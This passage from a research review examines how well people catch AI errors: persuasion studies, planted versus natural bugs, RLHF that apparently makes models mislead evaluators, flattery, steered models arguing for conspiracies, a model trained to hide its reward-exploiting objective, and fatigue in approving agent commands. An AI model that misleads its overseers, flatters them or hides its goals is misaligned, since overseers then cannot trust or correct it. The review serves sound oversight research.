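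These sensitivities are approximate and cover only questions on which the adviser disagreed with the student. The correct advice came from helpful advisers and the wrong advice from unhelpful ones, so different people judged each kind. On the first question, conversations persuaded 65 per cent of people when the adviser was right and 59 per cent when it was wrong, a small difference that grew over the next three questions.

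Jones and colleagues therefore pooled first and fifth questions from all four experiments, choosing those on which the adviser's record could not explain the result. Models persuaded people 81 per cent of the time when they argued for the truth and 71 per cent when they argued for a falsehood. The advantage of arguing for the truth was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50 per cent confident in their original answer and 17 points among those who were 90 per cent confident. It grew mostly because people who were correct became much harder to mislead as their confidence rose. Conversation may therefore help an expert who checks a familiar kind of report, but do little for someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject.

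Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not make people harder to persuade. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, whether the adviser was right or wrong.

### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited adults in the United States online and gave each decision-maker either another participant or GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, as an adviser. They told both kinds of adviser to defend an assigned answer. They called both "an advisor" and showed everyone the correct answers after each discussion. Some advisers were helpful and the rest were mixed.

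Across 1,319 discussions, people ended up agreeing with the model 83 per cent of the time and with the human advisers 65 per cent, a difference of 18 points, or 1.15 in log-odds (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 1.4). These rates include discussions in which the adviser and the decision-maker agreed from the start. When the two disagreed on the first question, the model persuaded 83 per cent of people and the human advisers persuaded 50 per cent.

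A good record made only the models more persuasive. On the fifth question, models with a helpful record persuaded 90 per cent of people and those with a mixed record persuaded 55 per cent. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent. The effect appeared with a one-line hint but not with a live human, so being able to talk back does not produce it.

The human advisers may have lost credibility by explaining their answers badly. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5. One told their partner that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. The advisers' messages were also much shorter, typically 56 characters compared with GPT-5's 237.

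In Wizard-of-Oz studies where a hidden person makes up the answers, the wizard can reply to objections, as a live model can. The problem is that people may rely less on the wizard's short and sometimes muddled explanations than on the model's. On the fifth question, decision-makers rejected 67 per cent of the false claims from humans and only 37 per cent of those from GPT-5. They also rejected correct claims from humans more often, 35 per cent against 22 per cent. Their sensitivity to whether a claim was correct was about 0.8 with human advisers and 0.4 with the model, although this difference could be due to chance.

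The human advisers were ordinary participants, and specialists would probably explain physics better. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models are more persuasive than skilled people as well.

### Fixed messages that contain arguments

A hint without reasons is an unusually weak script, since many scripted studies explain each answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairer comparison, part of three experiments with more than 42,000 adults in the United Kingdom. People rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the task. Some read a 200-word argument by a model, and others talked to the same model, which had instructions to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

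With GPT-4o, the written argument moved opinion by 6.1 points, and conversation moved it by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. The written argument therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, whereas the hint in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues persuaded two-fifths as many people as conversation did. The tasks are too different to subtract one result from the other, but the comparison suggests a good part of the 25-point gap arose because the hint gave no reasons.

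Conversations in the political experiments lasted nine minutes on average, so people also encountered more material than would fit in a 200-word message. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) describes an experiment that avoided this problem by giving people the same information about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game. Seventy-nine per cent of chatbot users said the subject had become more important to them, compared with 29 per cent of essay readers. How much people felt their intention to act had changed did not differ significantly between the formats. Whether a fixed text can replace a conversation may therefore depend on what researchers measure.

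Two smaller studies of political opinion found no clear advantage for conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two US experiments, each with more than 1,800 people, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 either wrote a single message or held a six-turn conversation. Every approach moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. Conversation did not do significantly better than one generic message, although the design could detect differences of 2 points or more.

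These results may be compatible with the British ones. Suppose conversation always moves opinion 50% more than a written message does. If the message moves opinion by 2.6 points, conversation would move it by 3.9, and Argyle and colleagues could not have detected a gap of 1.3 points. The British experiments had larger message effects and much bigger samples, so the same proportional advantage would have been easy to detect.

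Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, compared the two formats using GPT-4 in Hebrew. People changed 18.4 per cent of their answers to policy questions after reading the model's paragraphs and 19.2 per cent after chatting with it on Telegram. A Bayesian test favoured the conclusion that the formats were equally effective. But each format had only 50 people, who answered five questions each, so the study could have missed a true difference of several points. The percentages also include changes away from the model's opinion, which would blur any difference in persuasion.

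### Why persuasion is not the same as oversight

A model can make its overseer accept an error only by persuading them, so research on persuasion is relevant to oversight. However, persuasion researchers measure how far people move towards the model's position, whereas a good overseer moves only when that position is right. In the invented example below, two kinds of conversation are equally persuasive but affect oversight very differently.

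| | Fixed message | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All answers accepted, if half are wrong | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

Both conversations raise acceptance by 20 points. The first changes only people's criterion, while the second reduces their sensitivity to zero. A study of political opinion can't distinguish these effects because its questions have no agreed answers, and neither can a study in which the model always defends a falsehood.

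An average shift in opinion is also hard to translate into an overseer's decision, which is usually whether to approve or reject an output. A 9-point shift could mean that everyone moved by 9 points and nobody changed sides, or that a few people changed their minds completely. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the signing rate for real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but that the size of a conversation's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour. How much people learned was strongly associated with changes in attitude, but not with changes in behaviour.

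Studies of factual questions come closer to oversight, and they provide little evidence that letting people ask more questions is enough to improve it. In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, follow-up prompts to ChatGPT did not make people more accurate. When ChatGPT was wrong, participants' final answers agreed with it nine times and disagreed four times. The study had 16 participants, so it could have missed even a substantial benefit, but it examined errors that a live model made naturally.

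*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an attempt to improve people's judgement by showing them arguments from an older OpenAI model for both possible answers. The arguments did not raise overall accuracy, but people who saw them did better than others when the model's own guess was wrong. They may therefore have done worse when it was right, a trade-off that a persuasion study would not record.

### How a live reply changes reliance

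Hackenburg and colleagues found little benefit from one form of tailoring arguments to the person, which is the simplest explanation for why conversation is persuasive. Giving models a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some experiments details such as age and party, raised persuasion by only 0.4 points. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised it by 2.3 points compared with simply telling them to be persuasive.

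Across the instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, a conversation would need about ten more claims than a written message to produce its 3-point advantage, yet the average conversation contained only 5.6 claims in total. The number of claims therefore probably explains only part of the advantage.

Some of the rest may come from replying to what a person has just said, which is different from knowing their age or party. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes earlier research in which a chatbot asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and then replied to those reasons. Belief fell substantially, but the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without counterevidence. A relevant reply therefore seems to need evidence to change beliefs. Researchers could script answers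 to the most common objections, but the others would go unanswered.

More evidence can also make an overseer's job harder. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under their other instructions. People who talked to it under the information instruction also had more claims to check. The inaccuracies were probably a by-product, since telling another model to make up facts did not make it significantly more persuasive.

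Flattery is a second possible mechanism. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When the adviser complimented the participant in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, after adjustment for features of the participant's opening message, such as whether it expressed disagreement. The compliments were not randomly assigned, so the cause remains uncertain. GPT-5 was also much more persuasive than the human advisers even though it flattered people in only 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

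Live conversation can also expose a model's mistake. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10 would fill half the jar. The answer is day 9, but GPT-4.5 was sometimes told to argue for day 5, and it abandoned that answer in 54 per cent of those conversations. Across all the questions, models abandoned their position in 8 per cent of conversations when defending a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 when defending the truth. They gave up more often when the participant had disagreed at the outset. In those cases, models that gave up persuaded only 8 per cent of people, compared with 71 per cent for models that held firm.

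These concessions account for some of the advantage of true claims. When the researchers excluded them, the advantage shrank slightly and was no longer statistically significant. An AI limited to a fixed message can't make such concessions, so a script removes one of the ways people discover an error.

The model's questions might help too, not just the person's. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a paper on models that ask their users for clarification, cites earlier research in which questions designed to make people reason about a model's answer helped them spot flawed claims.

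How much a model's concessions protect people depends on the model. GPT-5 never abandoned its position in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the sourdough question and some others before testing it, but GPT-4.5 had abandoned 4.6 per cent of its false positions on the remaining questions. Both models were instructed not to change their answer. A model without such instructions might admit a mistake as soon as someone questions it, or it might give up a correct answer just as easily.

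## Errors written by experimenters and errors made by models

In their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose which wrong answers the model would defend. People who oversee a live model have to catch the errors it makes on its own. If those errors are harder to catch than planted ones, a scripted experiment will overstate how well people catch a live model's errors, and if they are easier, it will understate it.

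### Why the two kinds of error may differ

When a researcher changes one figure in a correct answer, the rest of the text may still support the old figure, whereas a language model that gets the figure wrong will often write an explanation to match. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Steven Shaw of the Wharton School describes AI as an adviser that "speaks with confidence" and "carries few markers of doubt".

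Models can also share their overseers' misconceptions, because they learn from text that people wrote. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested early models on 817 questions. The best, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people. The model gave false but informative answers to 42 per cent, and these often repeated popular misconceptions. Current models are far ahead of GPT-3, so these rates are out of date. But an overseer who shares a model's misconception still has no reason to check its answer.

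Something similar can happen with code, since models learn from public programs that contain bugs. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had models complete lines where programmers had made mistakes, then compared the completions with the buggy and corrected versions. In one set of results, Gemma-7b, a small Google model, produced 16 completions classed as correct, 15 as buggy and 64 as neither.

Training can also filter a model's errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve 20 per cent of the crude wrong answers and 60 per cent of the plausible ones, training will favour the plausible ones, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that raters miss.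 *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which training on human preferences makes models agree with their users more.

Experimenters' errors don't go through this filter. Researchers need errors that everyone will accept as errors once someone points them out, so they have reason to choose clear-cut ones. But these errors aren't necessarily crude, because an expert can hide an error more cleverly than a model would, or put it where a model would rarely go wrong.

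### Inserted and natural bugs in code review

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used both kinds of error in the same task, reviewing Python code written by ChatGPT. For the planted set, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code. They asked the contractors to test each bug on an AI reviewer and make sure the reviewer missed it in at least one of three attempts. For the natural set, they used code that ChatGPT had got wrong by itself and that an earlier human reviewer had given a low rating, with an explanation of the problem.

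Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. They more often fully described the serious problems when the bugs were natural than when they were planted. The planted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average, the opposite of what one would expect if experimenters wrote crude errors.

However, the natural set contained only bugs that someone had already caught. Suppose a model makes 100 errors: 50 easy ones that reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time, and 50 hard ones that they catch 30 per cent of the time. The first reviewer catches 45 easy errors and 15 hard ones, or 60 per cent of the total. If researchers give those 60 to an equally good second reviewer, that reviewer will catch 45 of them, or 75 per cent. Planted errors with a catch rate of 65 per cent would then look harder to catch than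 natural ones, although they are easier to catch than the model's errors as a whole.

Another result from the same paper suggests that reviewers miss many natural errors. The researchers ran an AI critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6 per cent received a similarly poor rating. The first figure covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even so, a set of previously detected bugs would have left these errors out.

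The kind of error also affected how well AI help appeared to work. The paper's main tool, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers trained to criticise code, mostly on examples with planted bugs. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time for planted bugs, but 63 per cent of the time for natural ones. A basic version of CriticGPT missed far fewer planted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, but its critiques of code with natural bugs could be less complete because it had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A developer who compared these two tools only on planted bugs could therefore have ranked them wrongly for real use.

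In an earlier OpenAI study, the benefit of AI help carried over better between deliberate flaws and ordinary ones. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in short summaries. Some summaries came from a model, some from people trying to write good ones, and some from people who had deliberately made them misleading. With a model's critiques, people found about 50 per cent more flaws in the ordinary summaries, and found the intended flaws in the misleading ones about 50 per cent more often. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first counts every criticism and the second counts only known flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Planted errors that match one model's mistakes may therefore be too easy to find to represent the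 mistakes of its successor.

AI help had less effect in a third test by McAleese and colleagues, in which ChatGPT wrote both the correct and the incorrect code. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard competition problem passed the tests and which failed. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the comparison was unfair to the critic, because they had generated many solutions to get a correct one but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution.

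Later research has described natural bugs in more detail. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites work by Tambon and colleagues that identified ten bug patterns in models' code that differ from those in human code. It also cites an analysis that found Codex, an older OpenAI coding model, made many of the same mistakes as people but also added irrelevant functions and used names that suggested the wrong algorithm. According to the paper, no earlier study had examined how many bugs in software repositories are likely to come from models. Without such figures, researchers who plant bugs have to guess at the natural proportions.

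### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to catch by comparing the same models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were checking, and nobody saw the same question twice.

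The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked programs. The catch rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

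| Task and reward | Errors caught before RLHF | Errors caught after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved after RLHF, but evaluators approved the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, they ended up doing worse than chance. They weren't making less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

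Training changed the models' errors. The question-answering model had sometimes defended one answer and ended up supporting the other, but after training its arguments were more consistent and it invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier version had passed 58.3 per cent, and its error was easy to find. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, its remaining errors misled people far less often.

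Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this effect came from faults in the training set-up. Their full analysis on ICLR Blogposts shows that the code cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward arguments that sounded good but could not check whether they were true. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

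They then repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still didn't rise while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code also cut short about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

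The criticism weakens the claim that normal training makes errors so much harder to catch. The human results still show how people responded to two sets of wrong answers. On the same questions, the share of errors people caught differed by 18 to 24 percentage points depending on how the model presented them. A researcher who plants an error and writes a poor argument for it could therefore badly overestimate how often people catch errors, even if the question is realistic. A model that always picks the same letter also makes errors on easy and hard questions alike, much like a researcher who plants errors at random.

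Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a program that tries to detect errors from a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used this kind of detector on a model they had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. It separated flawed from sound programs almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. It did little better than chance on the programs from the RLHF model. This may be because the first model had learned a distinct response to the trigger, while the second simply got the program wrong. The result concerns software rather than human reviewers, but it shows that a method can detect planted errors and fail on another kind.

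### ChatGPT's wrong explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied errors that a model had made itself, using recorded output. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, whether each of 200 claims was true and had it explain its answer. The claims came from a game in which people write statements meant to fool others. ChatGPT judged 78 per cent of them correctly. Eighty online workers, split into five groups of 16 that saw different kinds of help, then judged 20 claims each.

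| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

The first row shows one reason why planted errors may be too easy. People who saw no help scored 12 percentage points lower on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong than on the claims it got right. Natural errors seem to fall on questions that are also hard for people, although the size of this gap is uncertain because the group had 16 people.

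In the table, unaided people judged 59 per cent of all the claims correctly, but only 49 per cent of the claims ChatGPT got wrong. When they also saw ChatGPT's wrong explanation, they judged 35 per cent of those claims correctly. Harder claims therefore account for about 10 points of the 24-point drop, and the explanations for about 14. By this rough estimate, if a researcher had planted equally misleading explanations on randomly chosen claims, people would have judged about 45 per cent correctly, and the experiment would have overstated the catch rate by about 10 points.

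Natural errors also contained clues that a careful scriptwriter would probably remove. When people who saw only the explanation caught an error and said how, they most often said that ChatGPT had contradicted itself (40.7 per cent of cases). For example, it rejected a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave facts that supported the claim. One participant noticed that the explanation "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim".

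Asking ChatGPT to argue for both sides raised people's accuracy from 35 to 56 per cent on the claims it had got wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 per cent on the others. Sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from these averages, hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.76. People became less willing to accept ChatGPT's original verdict, but no better at telling when it was wrong. ChatGPT sometimes gave the same verdict in both arguments, so people could see that it couldn't make a good case for the other answer. A model steered into an error may reveal it in this way, when a model that has made a natural error would not.

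Later studies suggest that self-contradiction is an unreliable safeguard. Only a quarter of the explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' second study were inconsistent. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, models contradicted themselves less often after training. If newer models also write more consistent arguments when they are wrong, the 35 per cent that Si and colleagues measured could be too high for them. But newer models make fewer errors on claims like these, and the remaining errors may be of a different kind.

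### An assistant that gives intuitive wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used a steered model to plant errors that match human intuition. Their puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

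In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Those with access opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of the correct answers and 79.8 per cent of the wrong ones.

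A third experiment had 450 participants, some of whom earned a bonus for each correct answer and immediately learned whether they were right. The table shows the share of answers that people rejected after opening the chat, and the sensitivities calculated from those shares.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 |
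| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

The bonus and feedback doubled the catch rate and reduced false alarms, so people became better at judging the advice rather than just more suspicious of it. They still followed most of the wrong answers. Across all the experiments, which included 1,372 people, those who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2 per cent of the time, corrected it 19.7 per cent, and replaced it with another wrong answer 7.1 per cent.

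Random assignment gives this design an advantage over Si and colleagues' design. Each puzzle came with correct advice for some people and wrong advice for others, so the difficulty of the puzzles can't explain the difference in results. In the first experiment, people who worked alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to the chat solved 31.5 per cent of the puzzles on which it was set to give wrong answers, including people who never opened it. This drop of 14 points equals the drop that ChatGPT's natural errors caused among fact-checkers, but the fact-checkers all saw the wrong explanation, whereas only 53 per cent of the puzzle solvers opened the chat. If the wrong answers had no effect on people who never saw them, and the two groups would otherwise have done equally well, the drop among people who opened the chat was about 14.3 ÷ 0.53 = 27 points.

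The errors in this experiment were probably unusually hard to catch, because the AI confirmed what many people already thought. Some participants would have given the same wrong answer without its help, so the rate at which they "followed" it overstates its influence. Current models rarely get such puzzles wrong unless someone tells them to. The results are a good guide to what happens when a model and its overseer are prone to the same mistake, but not to how often this happens at work.

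A steered model can be persuasive without relying on intuition. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the models could raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI. A model told to mislead can pick the best available argument for a falsehood, whereas a model that makes a mistake while summarising a report may offer no argument for it.

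### Calibrating planted errors

The most direct way to make planted errors realistic is to copy natural ones. Researchers can collect a model's outputs from ordinary use, grade them, and draw a random sample of the errors. The grading has to be more accurate than the human checking they want to study, or the sample will contain only the errors that people notice. Wen and colleagues graded programs with an average of 34 tests each. For questions about passages, they took the correct answers from several people who had read the passages without a time limit.

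When no such standard exists, two graders can work independently, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together they have found 50, so they missed about 10. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both graders to find, which is likely when the errors come with convincing reasons.

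Researchers can also run the same model several times on each question and keep the questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. They can then show a random half of the participants the right answer and the other half the wrong one. This would combine the natural errors that Si and colleagues used with the random assignment in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The pairs of competition programs that McAleese and colleagues collected could be used this way. The method leaves out questions that the model always gets wrong, and participants would still see fixed text.

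If an experiment needs planted errors, for instance to put the same type of mistake in every document, researchers can match their difficulty to that of natural errors. They can have people check both sets in a pilot study, then keep the planted errors that people catch about as often as the natural ones. They need to match the mix of easy and hard errors as well as the average difficulty, because the mix affects which interventions work. Errors can also be equally difficult for different reasons. Suppose people in the pilot catch half of the planted errors, which contradict a source, and half of the natural ones, which contradict an earlier paragraph. Links to sources would then help people catch the planted errors but not the natural ones.

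Researchers could also have models write the errors. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs differ considerably from natural ones, and suggest training models to insert subtle bugs that are closer to ChatGPT's usual output. Replacing the contractors with models may also save money. But the errors a model inserts on request may differ from those it makes by accident, and some commercial models refuse to state falsehoods at all. Researchers would still need a sample of natural errors to check the results against.

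One way to check planted errors is to train a classifier to tell them from natural ones. If it does no better than chance, the planted errors at least have no obvious giveaway. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers for a related purpose, to detect whether contractors had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly at this, and larger ones did better. This ruled out a trivial clue to the tampering, but it didn't test whether the planted bugs resembled natural ones. The differences a classifier detects also might not be the ones that affect a person's judgment.

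### When serious errors are too rare to sample

All of these methods start from natural errors, and the most serious ones may be too rare to collect. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because many of ChatGPT's answers contained no severe problem. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 answers, researchers would have to check about 300,000 answers to collect 30 examples. The contractors typically spent 50 minutes on a review, so at that rate the work would take about 250,000 hours. Such errors could also do harm before researchers collect them.

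Some faults may not have appeared in any working model yet. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. They then ran an "auditing game" in which four teams tried to uncover this objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model so that others could test methods for finding such faults. No sample of natural cases exists that could replace such a model. Because the researchers planted the objective, they know whether a team has found it.

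This is a good reason to plant errors, but it doesn't make the catch rate apply to natural errors. If an auditing method fails on the planted objective, developers learn that they can't count on it, but if it succeeds, they learn only that it can find one fault of this type. The probe that Wen and colleagues tested had also succeeded on a planted fault.

Planted errors can still support a conclusion in one direction if researchers know whether they are easier or harder to catch than the model's own. People who miss most of the easier planted errors will probably miss most of the model's errors too. If the planted errors are harder and people catch most of them, they will probably do at least as well with the model, provided they check as carefully. For faults that nobody has seen in practice, researchers can plant several versions, from crude to subtle, and report how often people catch each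 one, which would show how subtle a fault has to be before people start to miss it.

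## Rare errors, optional checking and everyday use

Even if planted errors are as hard to catch as a model's own, people in an experiment may catch a larger share of errors than people at work would. Participants usually see errors often, know that their job is to judge the answers, and can reject an answer with a click. Someone using a model at work may see a serious mistake once a month, has other things to do, and may have to fix any answer they reject.

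### Why scripted systems are wrong so often

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) chose the AI's error rate so that they could detect careless agreement. They asked people to find the way out of mazes with a simulated AI that suggested one of four exits. In the easier version of the first study, people solved 30 mazes and the AI was wrong on six, an accuracy of 80 per cent. People in pilot studies had got 83.5 per cent right, so the AI was about as good as they were. If the AI had been much better than people, accepting every suggestion would have been a sensible strategy and hard to tell from carelessness.

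Before the test, participants practised on ten mazes with the AI and learned after each one whether their answer was correct. The AI got two of the ten wrong, so participants started the test knowing that it made mistakes and having some idea how often.

Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, set the AI's accuracy at 75 per cent and gave experimental control as the reason. Their 32 participants wore augmented-reality headsets and had 20 seconds to decide which of four coffee machines in a building would serve them soonest. In every eight trials with the AI, it suggested the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst once. Its average score is 0.75, with 1 point for the best machine, half a point for a middling one and none for the worst. But three of the eight suggestions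 (37.5 per cent) were not the best, and accepting any of those counted as overreliance.

Frequent errors also make an experiment affordable. The number of errors people have to see for a catch rate of *p* with a margin of error *E* is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *E*².

Estimating a catch rate near 50 per cent with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 96 errors. The number of outputs people must check to encounter that many depends on how common errors are.

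| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs to check | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 3.2 hours |
| 20% | 480 | 8 hours |
| 2% | 4,800 | 80 hours |

Comparing two interventions takes far more data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a warning raises the catch rate from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers need about 384 errors in each group. If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, each group would have to check about 19,200 outputs.

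These figures assume that the errors are independent, but one person's catches and misses tend to be correlated. If each person sees *m* errors and the correlation between results from the same person is *ρ*, the required number of errors is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With six errors per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so researchers need 192 errors from 32 people. At 2 per cent prevalence, each person would have to check about 300 outputs to see six errors.

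### What happens when errors are rare

In visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect occurs partly because people become less willing to report a target. For the same reason, the ideal reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.37 caught 75 per cent of wrong answers when half of all answers were wrong, but only 7 per cent when one in 20 was wrong.

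That fall in the catch rate matters, but so does the number of errors that get through. Out of 1,000 answers, the reviewer misses 125 of the 500 errors in the first case and about 46 of the 50 errors in the second. The reviewer also wrongly rejects about 125 correct answers in the first case and about 2 in the second. A low catch rate can therefore be reasonable when errors are rare and do little harm, but it is dangerous when a single missed error could delete a company's database.

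People who seldom find errors may also look less carefully. They tend to stop searching sooner, which lowers their sensitivity as well as their willingness to reject. Automation researchers describe a similar problem, complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely after it has worked well for a while. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. They argue that when an agent rarely needs help, people lose track of what it is doing and are less able to step in. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to the actions they approve. Their position paper offers an explanation but no new catch rates.

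Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people screen these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

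This design makes rare errors practical to study by showing one error to each of many people. If 96 people each see 50 requests, together they see 4,800 requests and 96 independent errors, as in the last row of the table. With 1,053 people, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

The decline over a session could reflect complacency, or it could have arisen because testers who clicked through requests quickly were more likely to reach 50 of them. The test also varied when the dangerous command appeared but not how common such commands were, so it can't show how much of the low catch rate came from rarity. A direct test would show everyone the same dangerous command, after giving some people frequent errors and others none.

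The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they weren't working on their own code. Real users have more to lose, but they could also be more absorbed in their projects. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publicise a low figure, because it was replacing the requests with an automated check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The announcement doesn't include how often testers refused safe commands, so readers can't calculate their sensitivity.

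### When rejecting an output means fixing it

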